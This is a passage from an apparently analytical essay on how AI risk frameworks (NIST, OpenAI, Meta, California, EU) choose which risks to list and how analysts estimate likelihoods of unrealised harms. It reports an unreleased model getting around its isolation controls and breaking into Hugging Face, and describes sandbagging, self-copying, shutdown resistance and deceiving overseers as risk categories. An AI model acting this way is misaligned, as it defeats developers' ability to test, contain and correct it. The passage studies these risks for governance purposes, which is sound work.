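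La Malfa and colleagues report shares by category only for the generated scenarios, so we can't fully compare them with the incidents. Li and colleagues' collection allows a rough check. Hallucination contributed to 11% of its incidents, while fabrication accounts for 57 of the 8,356 generated scenarios, or 0.7%. The categories don't match exactly, and Li and colleagues looked beyond the workplace, but the generated scenarios seem to cover different failures from the ones people report.

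La Malfa and colleagues warn against reading the 21.3% as an estimate of how often workers lose skills. They told the model to consider how people interact with agents, so it is not surprising that many scenarios do. A different prompt or a newer model might produce a different mix of scenarios.

La Malfa and colleagues also compared their categories with ten earlier classifications. Nine fully covered discrimination. Eight left out operational failures, such as an interrupted workflow, and the other two covered them only partly. The comparison favours their own taxonomy because they chose the categories. Even so, it shows that published lists often leave out the kind of loss that companies keep risk registers to prevent.

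A register has the opposite bias. In the generated scenarios, 91% of financial losses came from agents that replaced a worker. Of the operational failures, 39% were high severity and 21% were critical, while capability erosion was mostly "limited" in severity. A manager who sorted these scenarios by severity would deal with many of the operational failures first and might never get to the loss of skills.

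### What ethics and safety research share

Researchers disagree about which risks matter. A common account is that AI ethics deals with present harms and AI safety with future ones. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 1,775 ethics papers from the field's two main conferences with 1,780 safety papers from peer-reviewed publications and the websites of 35 laboratories and researchers.

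The common view that ethics papers cover present risks and safety papers cover hypothetical ones is partly right. Concerns found almost only in ethics papers include software that manages workers, data collection without consent, and automated decisions that people can't challenge. Those found almost only in safety papers include AI systems that improve themselves and groups of agents that collude. But safety researchers also study ordinary faults that are not hypothetical, such as errors on data unlike a model's training data.

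Both fields study systems whose decisions nobody can explain, benchmarks that don't measure what they are meant to, poor records of training data, weak governance and deliberate misuse. They are also both interested in how AI systems can learn human values.

Safety and ethics researchers often ask different questions about the same failure. Suppose a hospital starts using its model on patients from a new district. A safety researcher might ask whether the model's accuracy falls, and an ethics researcher whether it falls further for one group of patients than for another. The hospital needs both answers and could get them from the same data.

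Few papers connect the two fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to score how far each paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' ideas. By this measure, 95.4% of papers did neither to any real extent, and only 59 did both.

The 95.4% is not evidence of hostility, because a paper on a narrow technical problem may have no reason to discuss the other field, and a paper that mentions it in passing could still count as disengaged. The scores are also less certain than a figure with a decimal place implies. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers by hand, their agreement with the model was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, where 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores.

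Among the 163 papers that did engage or combine ideas, about three quarters in each field discussed what evidence a safety claim requires. Labeling the evidence for each risk would help both fields, whichever risks they consider most urgent.

### Why the gap persists

Academics usually get more credit for a new attack than for showing that an old one still fails against most companies. This incentive may help explain why the papers that Grosse and colleagues examined often assumed more capable attackers than real systems face, but none of these studies measures its effect. It also does little to explain why companies publish so few papers on their own products.

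Confidential data is a better-documented obstacle. Companies can see what users ask, how models respond and what goes wrong. Strauss and colleagues note that outsiders must rely on incidents reported in the press and small collections of chats. This limits academic research on deployed systems, but it doesn't explain why companies, which have the data, devote an even smaller share of their papers to the subject.

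Strauss and colleagues attribute the companies' research pattern partly to the risk of lawsuits, because detailed logs may reveal bias, privacy leaks or manipulation. They also blame the influence of thinking about existential risk, which directs attention to the model itself. Both explanations fit the pattern, but a count of papers can't establish why people wrote them. Strauss and colleagues propose giving academics limited samples of data and auditors deeper access, with legal protection for companies that share it.

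Short planning horizons matter mainly in product teams, such as the IBM developers who postponed safeguards. They matter less in the research departments of AI companies, some of which study dangers that may be years away.

The most convincing cause is that many researchers study a model, while a company has to manage a product that combines a model with tools, data, permissions and staff. *Unmitigated?* (2026) sampled 200 of the world's largest companies and classed 186 as deployers of AI. A company that buys its model usually can't retrain it, so a discovery about the model's inner workings doesn't give the company a control it can use. The company can restrict the model's access or add an approval step. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) makes a similar division among AI risk professionals, with people in industry approaching risk through operational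 controls and compliance, and researchers through experiments and tests of ability.

Practical demands shape auditors' lists too. In *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) present their audit firm's list and acknowledge that its best-developed parts are the ones that repeated client work forced them to make testable. Risks that nobody pays to test are therefore likely to stay vague. Of the list's 70 active subcategories, 32 are established and 38 are still "emerging". The firm sells audits, so it has an interest in criticising lists that only name risks, but this admission about its own list is credible.

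### What each side misses

A researcher who tests only the model can't tell how much harm a failure would do in a particular product. Galdon Clavell and colleagues cite a published test in which an early version of GPT-4 had email addresses in its prompt. The model revealed none when it had no examples of disclosure to follow, but it revealed them in 51% of trials after one example and in 84% after three. These results show how easily examples could lead the model to disclose addresses. A company would also need to know whether its product ever puts customers' addresses in the prompt, whether an outsider could supply such examples, and whether a filter would catch the answer.

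A company that relies on its own risk register misses harms that fall on outsiders, build up slowly or are nobody's job to manage. It can also miss a failure that many companies share. Suppose 1,000 firms use assistants built on the same model, and each has a manual backup for a one-day breakdown. Each firm might rate the breakdown as minor in its register. If all the assistants fail on the same day, the firms may find that their backups depend on the same few suppliers. Research on this problem is limited. Of the 163 papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined closely, only six were about whether systems that are safe individually are also safe together.

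One inexpensive remedy is to record the gaps. Galdon Clavell and colleagues leave an empty slot in a risk's entry when they know a way for the risk to occur but have no test for it, as with leaks of personal data between customers of a shared system. A company could treat the loss of employees' skills the same way, with "not known" under likelihood, a named owner and a review date. The owner might start by slipping deliberate errors into the assistant's work every few months and counting how many the employees catch.

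## How frameworks decide which risks to include

An owner can write "not known" beside a risk only if the risk is on the list. Published frameworks use very different rules to decide which risks to list. NIST looks for existing evidence. OpenAI reserves its strictest treatment for harms that nobody could have caused before advanced AI, many of which have never happened. A company that copies either list also adopts its rule for choosing risks, perhaps without noticing.

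### Evidence first

NIST's guide to generative AI covers only risks that had "an existing empirical evidence base" when it was written, and leaves out "speculative risks that may potentially arise in more advanced, future [generative AI] systems". This criterion explains most of the guide's list of twelve risks. By July 2024, chatbots had made up facts, models had leaked personal data, and people had used image generators to make fake nudes. None of the twelve entries covers a system that escapes its developer's control.

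The entry on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons is harder to explain, because NIST concedes that some of the abilities it describes are beyond existing tools. The most likely explanation is that the clause requires evidence about a risk but doesn't require that evidence to show harm. The studies of biological attack planning that NIST cites therefore count, even though they found that language models gave little help. Specialised AI tools for designing molecules also existed, and NIST discusses them separately.

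On that reading, any danger that somebody has tested for could qualify. Yet NIST did not list loss of control, even though researchers had tested GPT-4 in 2023 for the ability to copy itself and gather resources. Politics may have helped get weapons onto the list. NIST wrote the guide under an executive order from President Biden that had a separate section on such weapons.

NIST's website shows no revision of the clause. In June 2026 the agency's web page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, still listed the July 2024 guide and carried a notice that NIST was revising the broader 2023 framework, which the guide supplements. The delay matters more for NIST than for an organisation with a different rule, because a list that covers only risks with evidence at the time of writing has to be updated repeatedly.

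### OpenAI's five tests

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company handles the model abilities it considers most dangerous. Version 2, from April 2025, has a short list of "Tracked Categories". OpenAI measures these abilities before each major release and prepares safeguards for the point at which a model crosses a set level. An ability gets onto the list if the risk it creates passes five tests:

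- Plausible: someone can identify a causal path from the ability to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: a plausible threat model ends in death or grave injury for thousands of people, or in hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
- Net new: nobody could bring about the outcome as described with existing tools, such as those of 2021, and without frontier AI (the most advanced models).
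- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because nobody has a feasible remedy.

None of the five tests depends on whether the harm has ever happened. OpenAI notes that some risks may need significant safeguards even though the harms "have never been realized". A hypothetical risk can therefore pass all five tests, and a risk can fail even if it has thousands of documented cases.

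Three categories met OpenAI's criteria: biological and chemical abilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In the biological case, a novice with basic technical training could cause harm by using a model to make a known pathogen. OpenAI measures this ability with questions on five stages of the work, from the first idea to the release. The harm would clearly be severe. The risk is net new because the novice could not have done this with the tools of 2021, and it is irremediable because nobody can recall a pathogen after its release.

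Persuasion was a tracked category until version 2, when OpenAI removed it, saying it did not meet the criteria. OpenAI did not specify which criterion it fails. The likely candidates are severity, because it is hard to trace thousands of deaths to a propaganda campaign, and measurement, because researchers can test whether a chatbot changes a reader's mind about a tax but not whether a million such conversations would change an election. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company addresses persuasion through other measures, such as restricting political campaigning with its products and investigating influence operations.

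The measurability test makes sense for a list of commitments. OpenAI promises not to release a model above a certain level of ability until it has adequate safeguards, and the promise would be meaningless without a way to measure that level. The test makes much less sense as a guide to what could go wrong, and it is the easiest one to object to, because being unable to test for a danger does not make the danger smaller.

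Companies also have a good reason to ignore incident records when they choose these categories. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, justifies special treatment for risks with large-scale effects, a credible path to extreme harm, and damage that could be immediate or irreversible. Courts could learn from the Avianca case and fine the next lawyer, but people might not get the chance to apply what they learned from an engineered epidemic.

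### How much "net new" keeps out

The net-new test includes only harms that people could not already cause without frontier AI. On a plain reading, it excludes forged citations and ordinary phishing, because dishonest lawyers could always invent cases and scammers could already send phishing emails.

OpenAI's test can still admit familiar kinds of harm, because it counts an outcome as new if nobody could previously have achieved it "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". Criminals were breaking into company networks long before language models existed, so cyberattacks in general are not net new, but one person breaking into 1,000 well-defended networks in a week for $500 would be. This is roughly why OpenAI includes cybersecurity. The lower of its two thresholds for that risk, "High", concerns models that remove the bottlenecks on the scale of attacks.

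The same rewording would work for persuasion. Governments have always spread propaganda, but no single person in 2021 could hold tailored conversations with ten million voters. If OpenAI applied its tests consistently, persuasion must have failed one of the other tests.

A narrower definition could make a risk look less established in Weidinger and colleagues' taxonomy, while under OpenAI's rule it can make an old risk look new and so get it onto the list. An analyst who uses the rule should write down the scale, attacker and cost before deciding whether the risk meets it.

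Measuring risk against a fixed 2021 baseline reveals gradual increases that a baseline updated every year would hide. Suppose, with invented figures, that a novice had a 1% chance of making a dangerous pathogen with the tools of 2021, and that each of five successive models added two percentage points. Each model would look nearly harmless compared with the one before it, even though the chance had risen from 1% to 11% by the fifth.

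The amount of protection is less fixed than the baseline. OpenAI may relax its safeguards against a risk, while keeping that risk on its list, if another developer releases an equally dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to rigorously confirm that this had happened, publicly acknowledge the change, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer.

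### Where immature risks wait

Risks that fail a test do not all disappear. OpenAI has five "Research Categories" for abilities that could contribute to severe harm but do not yet meet the criteria:

- long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction
- sandbagging, in which a model performs differently in a safety test than it would in real conditions
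- autonomous replication and adaptation, in which a model survives, copies itself, resists shutdown and acquires resources
- undermining safeguards, for example by deceiving people or planting weaknesses in safety code
- nuclear and radiological abilities

OpenAI has deferred some of these risks because it cannot yet measure them rigorously. Others do no direct harm but could weaken protections against other risks. For example, a model that sandbags by hiding its skill in biology could pass a test it should fail.

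The nuclear category shows how much the choice of risks depends on measurement. The severity of a nuclear explosion is not in doubt, but OpenAI does not yet treat nuclear risk as a tracked category. It points out that much of the necessary knowledge is classified, so nobody can study the risk fully outside a classified setting. It also mentions physical barriers, such as access to fissile material.

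For each Research Category, OpenAI commits to developing threat models, working on better tests and publishing summaries of its findings where it can. An internal group of safety leaders reviews the results periodically. OpenAI also lists possible responses for each category, and for autonomous replication the response is to make it a Tracked Category. None of this work has a deadline, so a risk could remain a Research Category for years without OpenAI breaking a commitment. Still, keeping a list of such risks is a clear improvement on NIST's approach, in which a speculative risk has no entry and nobody is assigned to look for the missing evidence.

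In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described this as a rewrite already in progress. One cause was that, during testing, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The other was early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the higher cybersecurity threshold, "Critical". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, notes that most of the framework dates from December 2023.

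OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by early December 2026. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) judged that model by the Critical threshold, using almost the same words as version 2, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applied the framework again at release. The August announcement is mainly about safeguards during training and does not mention the five tests, so OpenAI may well keep them in the new version.

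### Definitions in law

California and the European Union have their own rules about which risks a framework must include, and companies have to follow them whatever their internal criteria. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in 2026, is meant to satisfy both California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It covers "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm", including the risk that a model materially contributes to a single incident above SB 53's threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses.

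A risk can be foreseeable without ever having happened, so this rule does not depend on incident records either. "Material" is vaguer than "foreseeable", but it roughly means that the model's part in the harm has to matter. That would rule out a case where an attacker only used a chatbot to correct the spelling in a ransom note.

California's legal threshold is far lower than the one in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's "thousands" of deaths or grave injuries is at least 20 times California's figure of 50, and its "hundreds of billions" of dollars is at least 100 times California's $1 billion. An attack that killed 200 people would count under the law but might not meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. OpenAI acknowledges that its two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently.

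The EU's AI Act defines a systemic risk, without specifying a number of deaths, as one that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models and has a significant effect on the EU market. The effect can come from the models' reach, or from "actual or reasonably foreseeable" damage to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition therefore treats documented and undocumented harms equally. The code of practice, which developers can use to show that they comply with the Act, names four systemic risks in particular: weapons of the kinds on NIST's list, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a sample developer framework drawn mainly from the code, has separate steps for identifying and analysing risks.

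OpenAI's Governance Framework has the same four categories. Having removed persuasion from one framework in 2025, OpenAI therefore included it in another in 2026 as harmful manipulation. This doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI changed its mind about the danger. When it announced the new document, OpenAI called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach and presented the Governance Framework as an application of it to particular legal duties.

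Companies do not necessarily test for every risk their frameworks list. OpenAI has graded tiers for the other three categories and estimates the probability and severity of harm in each, but it is still in the early stages of working out how to assess manipulation. In place of tiers for manipulation, it has only a note that its approach is "exploratory". It prefers to deal with influence operations by monitoring how people use its products after release. The tiers for loss of control are also exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement. Comparing only the headings of two companies' frameworks would miss differences like these.

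The laws also limit which models are covered. The Governance Framework depends on legal thresholds for the computing power used in training. The Preparedness Framework does not depend on these thresholds and applies to models that OpenAI has released, as well as some internal uses where a model might get around oversight. A small firm's chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice could fall outside both laws' rules for advanced models, regardless of how harmful the advice was.

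### Meta's catastrophic outcomes

Meta starts from catastrophic outcomes and works backwards. Its first framework, from February 2025, covered two domains: cybersecurity, and chemical and biological risks. According to a forum post titled *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, six catastrophic outcomes were in scope, including a fully automated break-in to a company network that has the best available protection. OpenAI credits this framework as one influence on its own five criteria.

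The Center for AI Policy objected in *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* that Meta had considered only misuse by people, leaving out systems that do damage without a malicious user. The second version of Meta's framework, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, adds loss of control as a third risk domain.

Meta holds workshops where internal and outside experts look for catastrophic outcomes and threat scenarios that could be enough to cause them. It then identifies the abilities a model would need for each scenario, and judges a given model by whether it would "substantially contribute" to one of them. Meta also has a group of possible outcomes that need more research before it can measure them, much like OpenAI's Research Categories. It reviews its framework at least once a year.

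The results of this procedure depend on who takes part. Experts on computer viruses will probably think of more ways to attack a power grid than to start a bank run with false rumours. NIST's rule depends instead on what researchers have already chosen to study.

### Three risks under six rules

The table applies each rule to three risks. Some entries are decisions the organisations have published. The others, including most of those on false statements, come from applying the published definitions.

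| Rule | False statements by chatbots | AI help with biological weapons | A system that evades its developer's control |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, 2024 guide | Included, as confabulation | Included, though studies had found little help | Excluded as speculative |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Excluded: too mild and mostly correctable | Included, as a Tracked Category | Mostly waiting, in the Research Categories |
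| OpenAI, Governance Framework | Excluded, unless the harm is severe | Included | Included, with mostly exploratory tiers |
| Meta, version 2 | Excluded: not catastrophic | Included | Included |
| California's SB 53 | Excluded, unless one incident crosses the threshold | Included | Included, if it could cross the same threshold |
| EU code of practice | Not named; possible if the effects are systemic | Included by name | Included by name |

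Help with biological weapons is the only one of the three risks that every rule includes. The company and legal rules include it because of its potential severity, and NIST's includes it because studies of it exist.

False statements are by far the best documented of the three, and only NIST clearly includes them. OpenAI's severity test shows why. If each of the 2,334 court decisions in Charlotin's database had cost the people involved $10,000 (an invented figure), the total would be about $23 million, thousands of times below the test's threshold of hundreds of billions of dollars.

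False medical advice is a harder case. Suppose that each year one in 100,000 of ChatGPT's roughly 700 million weekly users suffers a grave injury after following false advice. That would be 7,000 people, enough to meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. California's law would still not count it, because no single incident involves more than 50 people. Under OpenAI's rule, the harm would also have to pass the net-new test. The web was full of bad medical advice in 2021, but perhaps not advice that answered each patient's own questions, and the published criteria don't settle whether that difference makes the harm net new.

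Frameworks differ most in how they treat the risk that a system evades control. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework places self-copying and resistance to shutdown in its Research Categories, but it also counts a misaligned model as a route to harm within its Tracked Categories. A model with High cybersecurity ability needs safeguards against its own misconduct before the company uses it internally on a large scale. OpenAI followed this approach with Astra, planning separately for criminals misusing the model and for the model taking unauthorised actions.

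The Hugging Face break-in provides some of the evidence that was missing in 2024. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, models with reduced safeguards got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised Hugging Face's systems, although nobody had told them to target the company. The models were far from unstoppable, but the risk that a system "evades its developer's control" is no longer speculative in the narrow sense of getting out of a test environment. NIST could include that narrower risk in a revised guide without changing its clause.

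### The gaps one rule leaves

If a shop adopted OpenAI's five tests as the only rule for its risk register, the register would include biological weapons, which the shop can do almost nothing about. It would have no entry for false promises, even if the shop's customer-service chatbot invented a refund policy that the shop had to honour. It would also omit EchoLeak, because a leak of one company's files is far from severe enough. The sexualised images that people made with Grok would be left out too, although NIST has an entry for abusive imagery of this kind.

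A developer that relied only on NIST's 2024 list would have covered the refund policy case but had no entry for a model that breaks out of its test environment. It could have added one after the first break-in. Whether that is soon enough depends on how much harm the first case does. The shop can refund a customer and correct the chatbot, but if the first case could be an epidemic, the developer needs an entry before an incident occurs.

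California's definition does not cover harm that builds up in small increments, and Meta's excludes anything short of a catastrophe. The EU's is broader, but a developer could concentrate on the four named risks and give little attention to others. Nearly all of these rules do little to address the case of the employees who slowly lose the ability to spot an assistant's mistakes. NIST comes closest to covering it, with an entry on how people work with AI that includes over-reliance.

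A more complete rule would include a risk if there is a documented failure in real use or a credible path to severe, irreversible harm. Realisable risks such as EchoLeak need to count as documented failures as soon as a researcher demonstrates the flaw in a product. Otherwise, the company will wait until someone is harmed. The company would put other risks with a plausible path to harm on a waiting list, recording what evidence is missing and the date when someone will look for it again.

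The list would be longer than any of the six, but not everyone would need all of it. The shop could cover biological weapons in one line, with the model's supplier listed as responsible and a date for checking the supplier's latest safety report. A supplier that trains models would need a full threat model and its own tests. Neither would need a row for bad haircuts from the robot barber until a shop bought the robot.

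## Estimating the likelihood of harms that have not happened

Giving each entry on a waiting list a rough likelihood helps people decide which missing evidence to look for first. But there are no incidents to count for a harm that has never happened. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) argues that early estimates of such risks have to rely heavily on expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting probability judgements from specialists. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already uses it for power plants. An analyst can also break the harm into steps and estimate the likelihood of each, or ask forecasters how some future event would change their estimates and later check how accurate they were.

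### What 272 experts expected

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about the 24 risks in MIT's classification. It used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. The three rounds took place monthly from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

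For each risk, experts estimated the likelihood of five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic, by dividing 100 percentage points among them. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the global collapse of democracy. The experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", companies and governments add no new safeguards against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

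With business as usual, the experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest was 21.5%, for "dangerous capabilities", which covers abilities such as deception, weapons design and self-copying, whether the harm comes from misuse, an AI system's own aims or an accident.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
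| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Environmental harm and inequality also stayed above 10% with mitigations, and no risk fell below 5%. The order of the top risks means little because their 95% confidence intervals overlap, running from 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities and from 15.1% to 27.5% for weapons and cyberattacks.

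### One year and 24 risks

Many other forecasts are yearly, so it helps to convert the 21.5%. If the yearly chance q is constant, the chance of five years without a catastrophe is (1 − q)⁵:

(1 − q)⁵ = 1 − 0.215 = 0.785, so q = 1 − 0.785^(1/5) ≈ 0.047

That is about 4.7% a year, or one in 21, assuming a constant rate for simplicity. Yearly chances of 1%, 2%, 4%, 7% and 9.5% give almost the same five-year total and fit better with the idea that the danger grows as models improve. With those rates, someone planning for the first year would use 1% instead of 4.7%.

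Adding up the risks is harder. Even with mitigations, the panel gave each of the 24 at least a 5% chance of catastrophe. If the risks were independent and each had exactly that chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be:

1 − 0.95²⁴ ≈ 0.71

Nobody on the panel estimated this 71% figure. Saeri and colleagues did not ask about the chance of at least one catastrophe, and they point out that catastrophes are likely to be correlated. The headings also overlap. Suppose two companies race to release a model that turns out to be good at designing pathogens, and a terrorist uses it to start an epidemic. An expert could reasonably count that epidemic under competition, dangerous capabilities and weapons.

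If the 24 headings described six separate catastrophes, each under four names, the 71% would fall to 26%. If they all described the same catastrophe, the figure would be at most 12%, the largest single estimate. The panel's answers are compatible with anything from 12% to near certainty, so they can't support a claim about AI catastrophe as a whole.

### How literally to take the 21.5%

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she gives a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Saeri and colleagues warn that their panel may not be well calibrated. They chose specialists in AI risk, who may have no record of accurate forecasting, and earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters (people who have done unusually well in forecasting competitions). People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may also be more worried than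 their colleagues, and each of them rated the risks they work on. The percentages therefore summarise the panel's beliefs, which nobody has checked against how often such events happen.

The definition of catastrophe matters as much as calibration. The team set the financial threshold at $10 billion in a pilot, then raised it to $100 billion because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. Ordinary crime may reach even the higher threshold. Estimates of the worldwide cost of cybercrime run to hundreds of billions of dollars a year. If that cost were $300 billion and AI accounted for a tenth of it, losses over five years would total $150 billion. An expert who added up the years could call this catastrophic, even if no single event would be reported as a catastrophe.

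So the 21% for weapons and cyberattacks is not the probability of a million deaths. Forecasting tournaments that used a threshold of 800 million deaths produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. Some of that gap comes from differences in who answered, but much of it must come from the threshold.

### Multiplying along a chain

An analyst who distrusts a single number for a whole catastrophe can estimate its steps separately and multiply them. Each probability has to assume that the earlier steps have already happened:

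P(harm) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × P(s₃ | s₁, s₂) × …

The vertical bar means "given". The table gives invented estimates for five steps in a forecast that, by the end of 2028, an AI system keeps copies of itself running for a month on computers whose owners want it gone. It then gives the same estimates tripled.

| Step, given the ones before | Estimate | Three times higher |
|---|---|---|
| A model can copy itself despite ordinary security | 0.3 | 0.9 |
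| Somebody runs it with wide access and little supervision | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| It tries to copy itself | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| The copies get enough computing power for a month | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| The owners notice but fail to remove them in time | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| All five | 0.00036 | 0.087 |

The first column gives a chance of about one in 2,800 and the second about one in 11. A threefold error at each of five steps, always in the same direction, makes the product wrong by a factor of 3⁵, or 243. No single row looks outrageous, since two sensible people could easily disagree about whether the chance that such a model would try to copy itself is 0.2 or 0.6.

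Errors in different directions partly cancel. Suppose each of the five estimates is equally likely to be three times too high or three times too low, independently of the others. Of the 32 possible combinations, 20 leave the product wrong by a factor of three, ten by a factor of 27, and two by a factor of 243. But one person's errors often have a common cause. Someone who wrongly expects AI progress to stall will probably make several of the estimates too low.

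The same 32 combinations show why an average can mislead. In half of them the true chance is 0.012% or less, yet the average over all of them is 0.46%, and more than half of that average comes from the single worst combination. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in a contest on AI forecasts, Bates applies this argument to AI that escapes control. Bates's best estimate of the risk of catastrophe is about 1.6%, but Bates argues that averages are misleading when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude, and prefers to show the whole distribution. The average is still useful to an insurer, which pays for the rare bad combinations, but the middle of the distribution is more useful to someone asking what the risk most probably is.

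The structure of a chain can also make its estimate too low. Few AI systems could obtain a month's computing power, but one that has already broken through a company's security probably has a better chance than most. An analyst who ignores that earlier step will underestimate the probability of this one. The chain also leaves out other routes to the harm, such as a person stealing the model and spreading copies on purpose, so the total is too low.

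### Nine models of cyberattacks

SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, has led the construction of a full set of such estimates. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, model nine kinds of attack, from amateurs who send phishing emails to state hackers who spy on other governments. Each model multiplies four factors:

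expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 gangs each make 20 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000. The expected loss is $20 million a year. If AI raises these figures to 120 gangs, 25 attempts, 3% and $600,000, the expected loss rises to $54 million, which is 2.7 times as high even though no single factor grew by more than half.

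An attack's chance of success depends on a series of steps, all of which must succeed. The steps come from ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of conventional cyberattacks. Murray and colleagues first used crime statistics, case studies and expert review to estimate each factor for a world where attackers get no real help from AI. They then asked how each factor would change if an AI system could solve a particular task from one of two hacking tests, one made up of 40 competition puzzles and the other of 40 real software flaws.

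Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts invited agreed to take part. They gave estimates for only one risk model, ransomware attacks on small firms, because even that required 50 estimates from each person. For the other eight models, a language model produced estimates in the roles of five imaginary experts. A simulation then repeatedly drew random values from all the estimated ranges to produce a spread of possible losses.

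In seven of the nine models, the AI systems of late 2025 raised the expected loss. In the other two, espionage by the most capable states and ransomware attacks on large firms, the expected loss fell. The imaginary experts reasoned that AI tools would sometimes hinder skilled attackers. They also gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which lowered the average by leaving out rare, very expensive attacks. Because the narrower ranges are a flaw in the method, the fall is poor evidence that AI makes large firms safer.

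The comparison between people and the language model is probably the most useful result. Their estimates of the chance that a step succeeds differed by 6% on average. The language model's estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were often lower than people's, by as much as 70%. If three quantities were each 70% too low, their product would be too low by a factor of about 37. In the ransomware model, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was in places more than ten times the language model's.

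Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage. They publish the numbers so that experts can see exactly where they disagree, which they can't do when one person has written "high" and another "medium". Experts could start by examining persuasion of victims, which neither hacking test measures. The estimates for phishing are therefore based on how well an AI system solves technical puzzles.

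GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* models epidemics started by lone attackers more simply, combining historical cases, expert judgement and comparison with similar events. In this model, if AI enabled another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack, the yearly chance of such an epidemic might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%.

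### Forecasts with a condition attached

Forecasts of the form "if AI can do X, the risk becomes Y" are useful in practice because people will find out within a few years whether the condition has come true, even if the harm never happens.

*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (Forecasting Research Institute, July 2025) reports a study in which 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top general forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% assuming that AI matched the best of several teams of virologists on a test about fixing failed experiments.

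These two numbers imply something about the condition. A forecaster's overall estimate has to be an average of the estimates with and without the capability, weighted by how likely the capability is:

0.3% = 1.5% × p + r × (1 − p)

Here p is the chance that AI reaches the capability in time, and r is the risk if it doesn't. Since r can't be negative, p can be at most 0.2. Group medians need not satisfy this formula exactly, but the experts did not expect the capability soon, and most participants expected it after 2030.

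OpenAI's o3 model had reached that level of performance by April 2025. The institute discovered this when it worked with SecureBio, which developed the test, to evaluate current models. The experts' forecast of AI progress was wrong by at least five years, and the condition they had treated as distant was met before the study was published.

The experts were more hopeful about safeguards. They put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. Their estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against users trying to get round safety rules, and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders.

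By the formula, a consistent forecaster who learns only that the condition has come true moves to the conditional estimate, here 1.5%. Forecasters don't seem to have done so. When the institute surveyed another 77 people later in 2025, their median estimate for a similar outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%. The comparison is imperfect because the second group was different and its definition also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. Still, the result suggests that the second group took a model passing the test less seriously after it happened than the first group did when imagining it.

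### A laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial of whether language models help beginners with laboratory work. Active Site, a non-profit organisation, gave 153 novices eight weeks, laboratory materials and very little instruction. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use several AI models from the summer of 2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. The main tasks were to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus.

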